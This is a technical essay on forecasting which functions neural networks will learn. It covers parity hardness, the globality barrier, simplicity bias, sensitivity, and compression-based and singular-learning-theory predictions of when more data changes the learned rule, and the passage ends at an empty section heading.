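Transforming the output does not make parities easier to learn. A parity is a product of some of the ±1 inputs, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. Its square is therefore always 1, its cube is the output again, and no transformation adds information. If the inputs to x₁x₂x₃ are Gaussian instead, the square of the output correlates with x₁² − 1, and the target becomes easy to learn. The difficulty of learning a formula can therefore depend on the distribution of its inputs.

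*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) states that, with ±1 inputs, ordinary networks are conjectured to need about d^(k−1) online steps to learn a parity of k of the d inputs. Each further input in the parity multiplies that number by d. Slightly more than d examples are enough to identify the relevant inputs by solving a system of linear equations, but this method fails if random errors flip some of the outputs. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes the standard conjecture that, with such errors, every algorithm needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k.

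Parities can be hard to learn even when training doesn't get stuck in a bad local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model that combines its inputs in pairs, like a tree. The paper rules out the local minima that would normally trap such a model, and shows that a path of falling loss leads on from a half-learned parity. But the path is extremely flat. The loss changes roughly as the distance moved raised to a power of at least half the number of inputs, so with 50 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would change the loss by something like 0.1²⁵.

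These results limit what a forecaster can conclude from Poggio's argument that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning built from parts with few inputs. Parities and many cryptographic functions are compositionally sparse, and *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) acknowledges that learning arbitrary functions of this kind from inputs and outputs alone is infeasible in the worst case.

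### Tasks that require many tokens at once

The leap and the two exponents assume that inputs are independent, but the tokens in text are not. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure for transformers that applies to any input distribution. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives usable information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if this number stays constant as the input grows, a limit they call the "globality barrier".

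In their main example, the model sees a list of links that form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, and it has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. The researchers trained small transformers on this task with 512 new examples per step. Training time grew roughly exponentially with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n of 7 or more within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples. They proved the barrier for a variant with three rings, under technical assumptions about the transformer and its training.

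How the examples are generated matters as much as the question. When the links between points were random, a transformer got more than 80% right after about 2,000 training steps, apparently by using simple cues such as how many links a point has.

Written steps can break a global task into local ones. For a parity, the model can write the running product after each input: x₁, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃, and so on. Each entry depends on only two earlier tokens, the previous entry and the next input, so the globality degree drops to 2. For the rings, the model can start at one marked point and write down each next point until it reaches the other marked point or returns to the start, which lowers the degree to 3. Transformers learned both tasks easily with these steps.

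However, the training data had to include the steps. Chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute. But Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved for the three-ring variant that having room to write out steps does not by itself remove the barrier when training rewards only the final answer.

A model that has learned the steps of a task may still fail when a problem needs more of them than it saw in training. A transformer that had learned to follow paths of 6 links failed on paths of 12. It handled the longer paths when given an inductive scratchpad, which lets the model see only the question and the latest state when it writes the next one, so that it has to learn a single step it can repeat. With the same method, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits solved ones of 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on additions of up to 10 digits solved ones of 18. With a less natural input format,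 addition extended from 4 digits to 26.

### Asking where the steps come from

A version of the cup-shuffling task shows why a forecaster should look at the training data as well as the architecture. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies this version. The input lists k shuffles, and the answer also depends on k hidden shuffles, which are the same in every example and which the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can compute the answer, so five layers are enough for k = 16.

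If every training example uses all 16 pairs of shuffles, getting a few of the hidden shuffles right barely helps while the rest are still wrong. The paper proves that, in this case, a broad class of methods often used as a stand-in for gradient descent needs either a number of examples or a running time that grows exponentially with k. If training starts with one pair and moves on to 2, 4, 8 and 16, both grow only polynomially. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works. The architecture and the target are the same in each case, so someone forecasting from those alone could not tell which training runs would succeed.

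The easy examples or written steps need not make up most of the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parities of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included the running products, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the models' most likely response was still a guess without the running products, which was right half the time. But about a quarter of randomly sampled responses included them, and those were correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made these longer responses more common and quickly brought accuracy to 100%. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that this works as long as the share of training examples with running products is not exponentially small in the number of bits.

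Before forecasting that a model will learn a task, a forecaster should list the intermediate results the task needs and ask where training would supply each one. They could come from published worked solutions, easier versions of the same problem, or a reward for partial success. Long multiplication has all three, but recovering a modern cipher's key from pairs of plain and encrypted messages has almost none, because designers make sure that a partly correct key yields nothing readable. A larger model would help much more with multiplication than with recovering the key.

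The formulas do not carry over to a large language model. Most of the proofs are for two-layer networks with random inputs and a small, fixed number of relevant directions. They also assume that training starts from random weights, whereas a pretrained model already has features for words, facts and common procedures. A task that combines twenty raw tokens might combine only two of those features, and nobody knows how to count the leap in features. It is also unclear which exponent would apply, since language models see much of their text only once but train with large steps.

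A forecaster can instead train small models on versions of the task with more and more inputs, and measure how fast the number of examples needed grows. If doubling the number of inputs doubles the number of examples, the growth matches a leap of 1 or 2, and training will probably succeed on larger versions. If the number of examples quadruples, the growth matches a leap of 3. If each additional reasoning step multiplies the number of examples, as with the rings, more data of the same kind will add only a few steps, and the forecast should depend on whether someone will supply easier examples or written solutions.

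## Judging which of the functions that fit the data will be learned

Because many functions fit the same training data, a forecaster needs to know what kind of function training tends to reach.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary neural networks can compute senseless functions as well as sensible ones. They gave the training images in a standard dataset random labels, and the networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images. This success can't be explained by the networks being able to compute only a few functions, in which case almost any good fit would have to be close to the target. Something else makes them more likely to learn sensible functions when the labels allow it.

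The main proposed explanation for which function a network learns is a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn functions with short descriptions. Researchers have measured this bias in small networks, but they disagree about how much comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. Some philosophers doubt that it explains good performance at all.

### The prior over functions

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. In a tiny network, we can find it by counting. Take one unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three weights w₁, w₂ and b, each −1, 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. There are 27 settings of the weights and 16 functions of two bits. Twelve settings compute "always 0", four compute "always 1", and the other eleven each compute a different function. No setting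 computes the remaining three functions, one of which is "exactly one input is 1". So P(always 0) is 12/27, or about 44%.

Suppose the training data show that the output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). Four functions fit, and a learner with no bias would give each a 25% chance. But 15 of the 27 settings fit the data, and 12 of those compute "always 0", so drawing random weights until they fit the data will produce "always 0" 80% of the time. This is Bayes' rule for data without errors, which discards the functions that don't fit and rescales the prior of the rest.

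For larger networks, theorists look for a property of f that predicts P(f). A function of seven bits is a list of 128 outputs, one for each input. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the list. "Copy the first input" has a short program because its list is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. A list of 128 coin flips usually has no program much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can compute K in general, so researchers substitute a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. This measure counts the new phrases that appear in the list from start to end, so repetitive lists score low.

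With this stand-in for K, the prior obeys an approximate upper bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 1,024. One reason for such a bias is that if a narrow network can compute a function, many weights in a wide network that computes it can vary without changing the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute.

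### Why the strength of the bias matters

A preference for simple functions is not enough by itself, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the prior of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias does not cancel the growth:

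| Prior of a single function | Total prior at K = 100, relative to K = 20 |
|---|---|
| Falls as 2^(−K) | 1 |
| Falls as 2^(−0.9K) | 2^8 = 256 |
| Equal for all functions | 2^80, or about 10^24 |

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this cancellation affects learning (Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simple explanations). They used a fully connected network with ten layers of 40 units to learn functions of seven bits. The network's activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve, which let them vary the bias towards simple functions by changing the spread of the random weights. A wider spread weakens the bias. With ReLU, the spread makes hardly any difference.

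The estimates of the priors come from 100 million random settings. With a spread of 1, every level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most settings produced complex functions because there are so many of them.

They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit, did no better than chance. The networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a spread of 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The networks with a spread of 1 typically learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 typically learned a more complex one.

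In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the error of the network with a spread of 1 barely changed. That network could compute the more complex functions but almost never learned them, so its bias toward simple functions had the same effect as restricting the set of candidate functions in classical statistics.

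They also tried to predict what SGD would find by multiplying the prior by a likelihood, the chance that a function fits m random examples. For a function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs, this chance is (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, it is about 1 in 850 for a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, and 1 in 2^64 for one that is wrong on half. At each level of complexity, they averaged the likelihood over the five most accurate functions and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that 1,000 training runs found, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

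This is strong evidence that the prior matters, but it isn't a forecasting method. Calculating ε requires the target's output on every input, which a forecaster doesn't have. The prediction is also only about how complex the learned function is, and two equally complex functions can disagree on every new input.

As the theory would suggest, a wider spread and more layers both raised the error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Those networks were too large for anyone to calculate the likelihoods.

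### How much gradient descent adds

Drawing random weights until they fit the data is far too slow for real training, so the prior is useful only if gradient descent reaches similar functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the probability that SGD ends at a given function with the probability that random weights compute that function, given that they fit the data. The two were closely correlated across a range of networks and datasets. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the bias, although tuning the training method causes smaller differences.

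A related idea, the volume hypothesis, is that the volume of a region of weight space is the main thing, apart from the loss, that determines which networks gradient descent produces, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025). Direct tests have given conflicting results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that such networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and reported in 2026 that networks with typical well-fitting weights often did at least as well as those trained with SGD.

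Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. Guessing the labels of 600 images in ten classes would succeed once in 10^600 attempts, so they used a method from physics. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and updates an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It steers away from common combinations so that it visits rare ones, such as a perfect fit, often enough to measure them. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

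For their smallest network, typical test accuracies were:

| Training images | MNIST, random weights | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random weights | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap between the random and trained networks shrinks from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The error rates support this less clearly. As the number of images grows from 30 to 600, the ratio of the random networks' errors to the trained networks' errors falls from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST but rises from 1.7 to 2.2 on MNIST.

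The answer can also depend on the network's shape. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying other tables together. The target table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are mixtures of the same few patterns.

They proved that, for certain activation functions, random search gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide network, the entries of a product of random tables behave like independent random numbers, so measuring some gives no information about the rest. They also proved that, for networks without nonlinear steps, random search becomes perfect as depth increases. Multiplying many random tables tends to leave one dominant pattern, so the random draws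 already have nearly the right structure. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

Training can also erase the influence of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With small SGD steps, every run fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending the training to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this range. With Adam and two other methods that adapt their steps, the range shrank to between 4.0 and 4.7 points. With a well-tuned SGD recipe that used larger steps and a penalty on large weights, the range was zero and accuracy was 94.2%.

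The spread of the starting weights, which mattered so much for the seven-bit functions, may therefore be irrelevant under a modern training recipe. There could still be a simplicity bias, since training might reach equally simple functions from every starting point, but sampling an untrained network won't reveal the trained network's bias. A forecaster should consider the architecture and training recipe together, and be wary of reusing measurements when either one changes.

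### Which tasks the bias suits

Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. They drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the output oscillates and how well it compresses. ReLU, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales internal values) favoured simple functions. Transformers get their bias from these same components. With other components, the researchers could build networks biased towards any level of complexity.

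In 2025, the group let an algorithm choose the activation function for each task. On images, the best curves it found were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother variant GeLU. On tabular data and modular arithmetic, it found curves that did better because they made complex functions more likely. Tabular data often follows abrupt rules, such as a person qualifying for a pension at 67 but not at 66, and a bias towards smooth functions makes such jumps harder to learn.

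In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to small transformers. They replaced the GeLU and softmax functions with adjustable curves, tuned the curves on held-out data from one task, froze them, and trained new models from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned models learned two to three times as fast. On several tasks, results also varied less between random starts.

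However, a design tuned for one algorithmic task rarely helped with another unless the two were closely related, such as adding numbers written forwards and adding numbers written backwards. Many tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks. For ordinary language and computer code, the gains from tuning were small, but they carried over much better between datasets.

The standard transformer's bias therefore suits language fairly well and arithmetic poorly. If a small standard transformer learns an algorithmic task slowly, that is weak evidence that transformers in general will struggle with it, since a modest change to the design may be enough to fix this. But the tuning used examples from the task. When the task was to copy sequences longer than those in training, the tuning used sequences somewhat longer than any the weights were trained on. So these experiments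 don't show that anyone can find a better bias for a task without data on it.

### Sensitivity

For transformers, sensitivity is often a more useful measure than description length. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Averaging over all inputs gives:

| Function of seven bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 |
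| Copy the first bit | 1 |
| Majority (are most bits 1?) | 2.2 |
| Typical random function | 3.5 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | 7 |

For majority, flipping a single bit can change the output only if the input has three or four 1s. Of the 128 inputs, 70 do, and each has four such bits, so the average sensitivity is 280/128, or about 2.2.

Parity is hard for networks to learn from inputs and outputs alone. A forecaster could predict this from parity's sensitivity, which is the highest possible, but would expect the opposite from program length, because parity has a very short description.

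Bhattamishra and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers with random weights tend to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time. The transformers also settled on less sensitive functions after training on Boolean functions. When the target depended on only a few of the input bits, the transformers generalized almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

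Part of the cause is that attention averages over positions. In an input of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes a plain average by 0.001. To compute parity from that average, a transformer has to give opposite answers for 500 and 501 ones. If the weight that scales the average is off by 0.2%, an input with 500 ones looks like one with 501, and the answer flips. In an input of ten bits with five ones, the same error shifts the count by 0.01.

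Hahn and Rofin proved a general version of this in 2024. When a transformer's output is sensitive to many positions in a long input, its weights are at an isolated point, where small changes to them stop it from computing the function. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such points. A transformer can avoid the problem by writing out the running parity step by step.

A forecaster can use sensitivity as a quick check. The overall tone of a product review has low sensitivity, since changing one word rarely reverses it. The validity of a 13-digit book number (ISBN) is extremely sensitive, because changing any single digit makes a valid number invalid. If a transformer has to learn both tasks from labelled examples and answer in one pass, it should learn to judge tone much more easily. If it can write out the sum or run code, checking ISBNs becomes easy too.

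### Whether simplicity explains anything

One objection is that description length depends on the language. In a language with a one-symbol command for x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), that function is simpler than f(x) = x. The standard reply is that, by the invariance theorem, switching from one universal programming language to another changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. A constant of 1,000 bits is negligible for a gigabyte of text, but it could reverse every comparison between functions from seven bits to one bit, whose outputs can all be listed in 128 bits.

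The claim that networks are biased toward simple functions is informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity independently of the network. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, we can turn any prior into a code that gives likelier functions shorter descriptions. A function with a prior probability of 1/8, for example, gets a 3-bit description. If "simple" means having a short description in a code built from the learner's own prior, every learner prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues used an independent measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, and report that other measures gave similar results.

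Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good performance on new data. Classical theorems are about sets of functions. Suppose someone chooses 361 candidate functions in advance, and one of them fits 100 randomly drawn examples perfectly. With 95% confidence, it is wrong on at most about 9% of new inputs, because (ln 361 + ln 20)/100 is 0.089. This holds for any 361 candidates, even patternless ones, so the guarantee comes from their small number. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of deep learning draw unearned support from these theorems by using the same word, "simplicity", for a property of single functions.

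The best reply is a theorem, cited by Mingard and colleagues, that uses the prior to bound the error. If P(S) is the probability that random weights fit all m training examples, the error is at most roughly ln(1/P(S))/m. If one random draw in a million fits 100 examples, the bound is 13.8/100, or 14%. A learner with no bias toward any function fits 100 yes-or-no labels once in 2^100 draws, so its bound is 69%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that bounds of this type are tight only if functions with a high prior fit the data. Whether such functions fit depends on the task and can't be derived from the theorem.

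They consider several assumptions that could fill this gap. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Others apply only to particular domains. These domain-specific assumptions fit the evidence best, because the same bias helps on images and hurts on some tabular datasets.

### Solomonoff induction as an ideal

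Some theorists look for a more general justification in Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method from the 1960s. It treats every possible program as a predictor and averages their predictions, giving a program of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). Its total cross-entropy loss exceeds that of any one program by at most about L bits, however long the data. For a 1,000-bit program and a million tokens of data, the excess is at most about 0.001 bits per token.

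Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this helps to explain real networks. No computer can carry out the method, and no computable predictor can replace it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that, for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considered at most 50% likely. Sterkenburg also argues that, with a suitable choice of programming language, any working algorithm counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. He finds Mingard and colleagues' measurements interesting, but argues that calling the prior an approximation of a universal one adds nothing. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data the prior suits.

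Ebtekar and colleagues defend universal induction by measuring a program's length relative to everything the learner can already look up, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For someone with access to a library, "Text of *Hamlet*" is a short description of the whole play. They prove that, apart from a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They argue that no realistic method does substantially better, because short programs cannot create such information.

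The theorem answers much of the objection about language, because the learner's resources determine the language. But it assumes unlimited computing time, and a real network is at best a rough approximation of such a learner. Ebtekar and colleagues cite suggestive evidence, including networks that learned to imitate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. They leave open whether the bias in a network's weights favours all short programs, and how practical training affects that bias.

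It is most useful for a forecaster to know that how simple a function is for a pretrained language model depends partly on what the model learned from its training data. A task in a familiar programming language should therefore take fewer examples to learn than the same task in an invented one, even if both versions are equally complex on paper.

### Using the bias in a forecast

The bias lets a forecaster predict that a network will probably learn the shorter of two rules that both fit the training data. If the data include only the courier's short trips, a network will probably learn the flat rate, even if it could compute the surcharge. Adding parameters alone doesn't fix this, but examples of longer trips rule out the flat rate. If the short rule is correct, the same bias helps the network generalize from few examples.

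To make a testable prediction that a network will learn the simplest rule, a forecaster has to name the candidate rules and the measure of simplicity before seeing the results. Otherwise, almost any outcome is compatible with the prediction. For example, a forecaster could predict that at least eight of ten small transformers will follow the less sensitive of two rules on inputs where the rules disagree. That prediction would be wrong if seven or fewer did.

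Forecasters can't yet make numerical predictions for large models, because most measurements come from toy systems. The best test of the prior used functions of seven bits, and the random-weight comparison used at most 600 images and weights of ±1. Nobody has measured P(f) for the functions a large language model learns, and random sampling would never find one that writes fluent text. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the initial bias. A forecaster who cites their result to argue that a large model will find the true rule behind its data is extrapolating from a network that learned lists of 128 bits.

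## Predicting when more data will change the function learned

If the training data include a few of the courier's long trips, the flat rate no longer fits perfectly, but a network may keep using it because a simple rule is easier to learn. The rule's total error grows as examples are added. With enough data, reducing that error outweighs the difficulty of learning a more complex rule. Two related theories give formulas for when that should happen.

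### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the courier's past fees to a colleague who already knows the distances. The sender can describe a pricing rule and then correct the deliveries that the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message, called a two-part code, as short as possible:

message length = bits for the rule + n × (average bits of correction per delivery)

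Say the flat rate takes 20 bits to describe, the rule with a surcharge for long deliveries takes 50, and each correction takes 10. If one delivery in 100 is long, the flat rate needs an average of 0.1 bits of corrections per delivery, so the two total descriptions are equally long after 300 deliveries, and the surcharge rule's is shorter after that. If one delivery in 1,000 is long, that point comes after 3,000 deliveries. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the two rules disagree in the data, as well as how much data there is.

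*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks switch rules at the amount of data this calculation predicts. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digits were coloured, and some images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels.

In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn, but relying on it requires about 0.81 bits of corrections per image. The calculation predicts that networks will use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

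In the other setting, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label at most 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, because the images used two opposite colour codes equally often. The watermark showed which code applied, so colour and watermark together determined the label. But each code had 50 watermark patterns, and a network had to memorize all 100 to use them fully. In this setting, the calculation predicts that a network will use shape first and the watermark later.

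Nobody can write down the shortest description of a rule inside a network, so Marty and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns the rule. They shuffled all the other features, trained new networks on larger and larger sets, and added up how much worse the early networks predicted the next images than the final one did. For example, if the early networks do worse by an average of 0.4 bits per image over the first 2,000 images and the gap then disappears, the rule's length is 800 bits.

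The networks followed the predicted order in both settings. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns made them switch to the watermark later. The networks switched gradually, whereas the calculation predicts a sudden switch.

Switching to the watermark made the networks less reliable, because a rule based on the watermark fails as soon as the patterns change. More data can therefore move a network away from the intended rule if the training data contain a better predictor.

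This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, but the method needs a lot of information in advance. The researchers knew all the candidate rules, could isolate each one, and had enough data for networks to learn it. Because every point on a learning curve required a new network, they used only small networks with two hidden layers.

### Many weights for one function

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which derives a similar trade-off from the geometry of a network's weights. Suppose the courier network has two weights, so that f(x) = a·b·x. Every pair of weights whose product is 3 gives the flat rate, such as a = 1 and b = 3, or a = 2 and b = 1.5. Much of classical statistics assumes that different weights always give different functions. Models that break this assumption, including all neural networks, are called singular.

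The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with a loss within a small amount ε of the solution's loss is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a network has ten weights and the loss rises with the square of the change in each, λ is 10/2 = 5, so dividing ε by 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^10. If two of the ten weights can vary freely without affecting the loss, λ is 8/2 = 4, and the same change in ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^8.

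The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every weight setting a probability and updates it as data arrive. With n examples, a difference of 1/n in average loss adds up to only 1 over the whole dataset, which is too little to tell two settings apart. The volume of settings that are this close to a solution is about n^(−λ), and the data multiply the probability of each by about e^(−nL), where L is the solution's loss. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

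F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The free energy includes a penalty for complexity that grows slowly with n, because more data justify setting the weights more precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the two theories by proving that a two-part code exists in which this penalty is about λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complex one has λ = 60 and a loss that is 0.010 lower per example, measured with natural logarithms. The complex solution saves 0.010n in loss and costs an extra 50 ln n in complexity:

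| Examples, n | Saved in loss | Extra cost of complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Complex |

The switch is abrupt. A thousand examples past the break-even point, the odds favour the complex solution by about 9,000 to 1. Yet the loss falls by only 0.010, which would be easy to miss on a loss curve.

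The predicted switch point is sensitive to the inputs. If the difference in loss is 0.008 instead of 0.010, the switch moves from 54,500 examples to about 69,700. The formula also omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n. If these add 100 to the complex solution's penalty, the switch moves from 54,500 to about 65,400. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical essay, says that in networks with very many weights the error from such approximations can be enormous at any realistic amount of data.

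### What measurements of λ have predicted

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by randomly moving the trained weights, while pulling them back towards the solution, and recording how much the loss rises.

Estimates of λ are reasonable in a simple case where theory gives the answer. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested them on linear networks that compress 100 inputs into r hidden units. In theory, λ for these networks is 100r − 0.5r². The curve that best fitted the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is roughly 13% too low.

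Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. As expected, solutions with a higher λ tolerated less rounding. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values the weights needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). This suggests the estimates reflect a real property of large models, although they depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values. The result can be used to predict how far a model can be compressed, but not when it will change.

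Other studies have looked for changes during training. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, told Filan that a language model with about 3 million parameters went through four or five stages that were mostly invisible in its loss curve. The researchers identified these stages after training, so they did not forecast them.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for λ in two-layer networks that square their hidden values and learn to add numbers on a clock face. For a clock with seven numbers and a network with ten hidden units, the formula typically gives λ = 100. A solution that effectively uses only four of the units would have λ = 40, under some technical conditions. The estimated λ tracked the moment when the networks began to do well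 on new sums, long after they had fitted the training data (a delay known as grokking). But the amount of data was fixed, so the free-energy formula, which ranks solutions, could not predict that moment. Cullen and colleagues treat when SGD moves between solutions as a separate question.

Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay directly from the difference in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on a similar task, 168 made the switch. The delay and the difference were related in the expected direction, but only weakly. In another type of small network, the direction of the relationship depended on how the analysis detected the switches.

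The most successful prediction uses a related formula without λ. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of balls drawn from urns, and on two other tasks of the same form. A model can either memorize the training urns and work out which one a sequence comes from, or estimate the mix of balls from the sequence alone, which also works for new urns. With an intermediate number of training urns, the models first estimated the mix from the sequence and later switched to memorizing.

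The formula puts the switch at the training step

N* = (extra complexity of memorizing ÷ its advantage in loss)^(1/(1−α))

where α describes how quickly loss falls during training, and the complexity and loss terms contain two more fitted constants. Complexity is based on the compressed size of the code and data each method needs. If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio quadruples the time to the switch. After fitting the three constants to part of the data from 11 training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the models' outputs in other conditions almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.97 on the linear-regression task. They also correctly predicted that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of urns, although the last switches they observed departed from the curve.

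A trade-off between loss and complexity can fit the results well without being the cause of the switch. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes similar behaviour in a one-layer model to how fast two parts of the network learn. Each part reduces the errors left for the other to learn from, so the faster part can slow the other's learning. If this is right, changing the training method could change where the switch occurs, even with the same data and candidate solutions.

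### Learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes more broadly that training searches for a simple program that explains the data, where a program is anything built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. The strongest evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. In one image classifier, a unit that responds to dogs' heads takes its inputs from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A small transformer trained on clock-face addition represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds the angles.

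The account helps explain why more data could change the function in stages. If simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones that share their parts, training can add one part at a time. Furman presents this as speculation and names two unsolved problems. The first is how to define a program in a space of continuous weights. A lookup table and an algorithm can compute the same function, and a smooth path between their weights has no obvious point where one becomes the other. Weights that have no effect may help with the definition, since a network with a unit that never responds acts like a smaller network. The second problem is how gradient descent finds good programs when a direct search would take exponentially long.

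The clearest examples come from a few networks that are unusually easy to interpret, so they don't establish that most networks learn this way. Gradient descent also rarely learns parities from inputs and outputs alone, even though short programs can compute them. For now, the account suggests what to look for inside a model, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the model will switch to a different function.

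### Objections to singular learning theory

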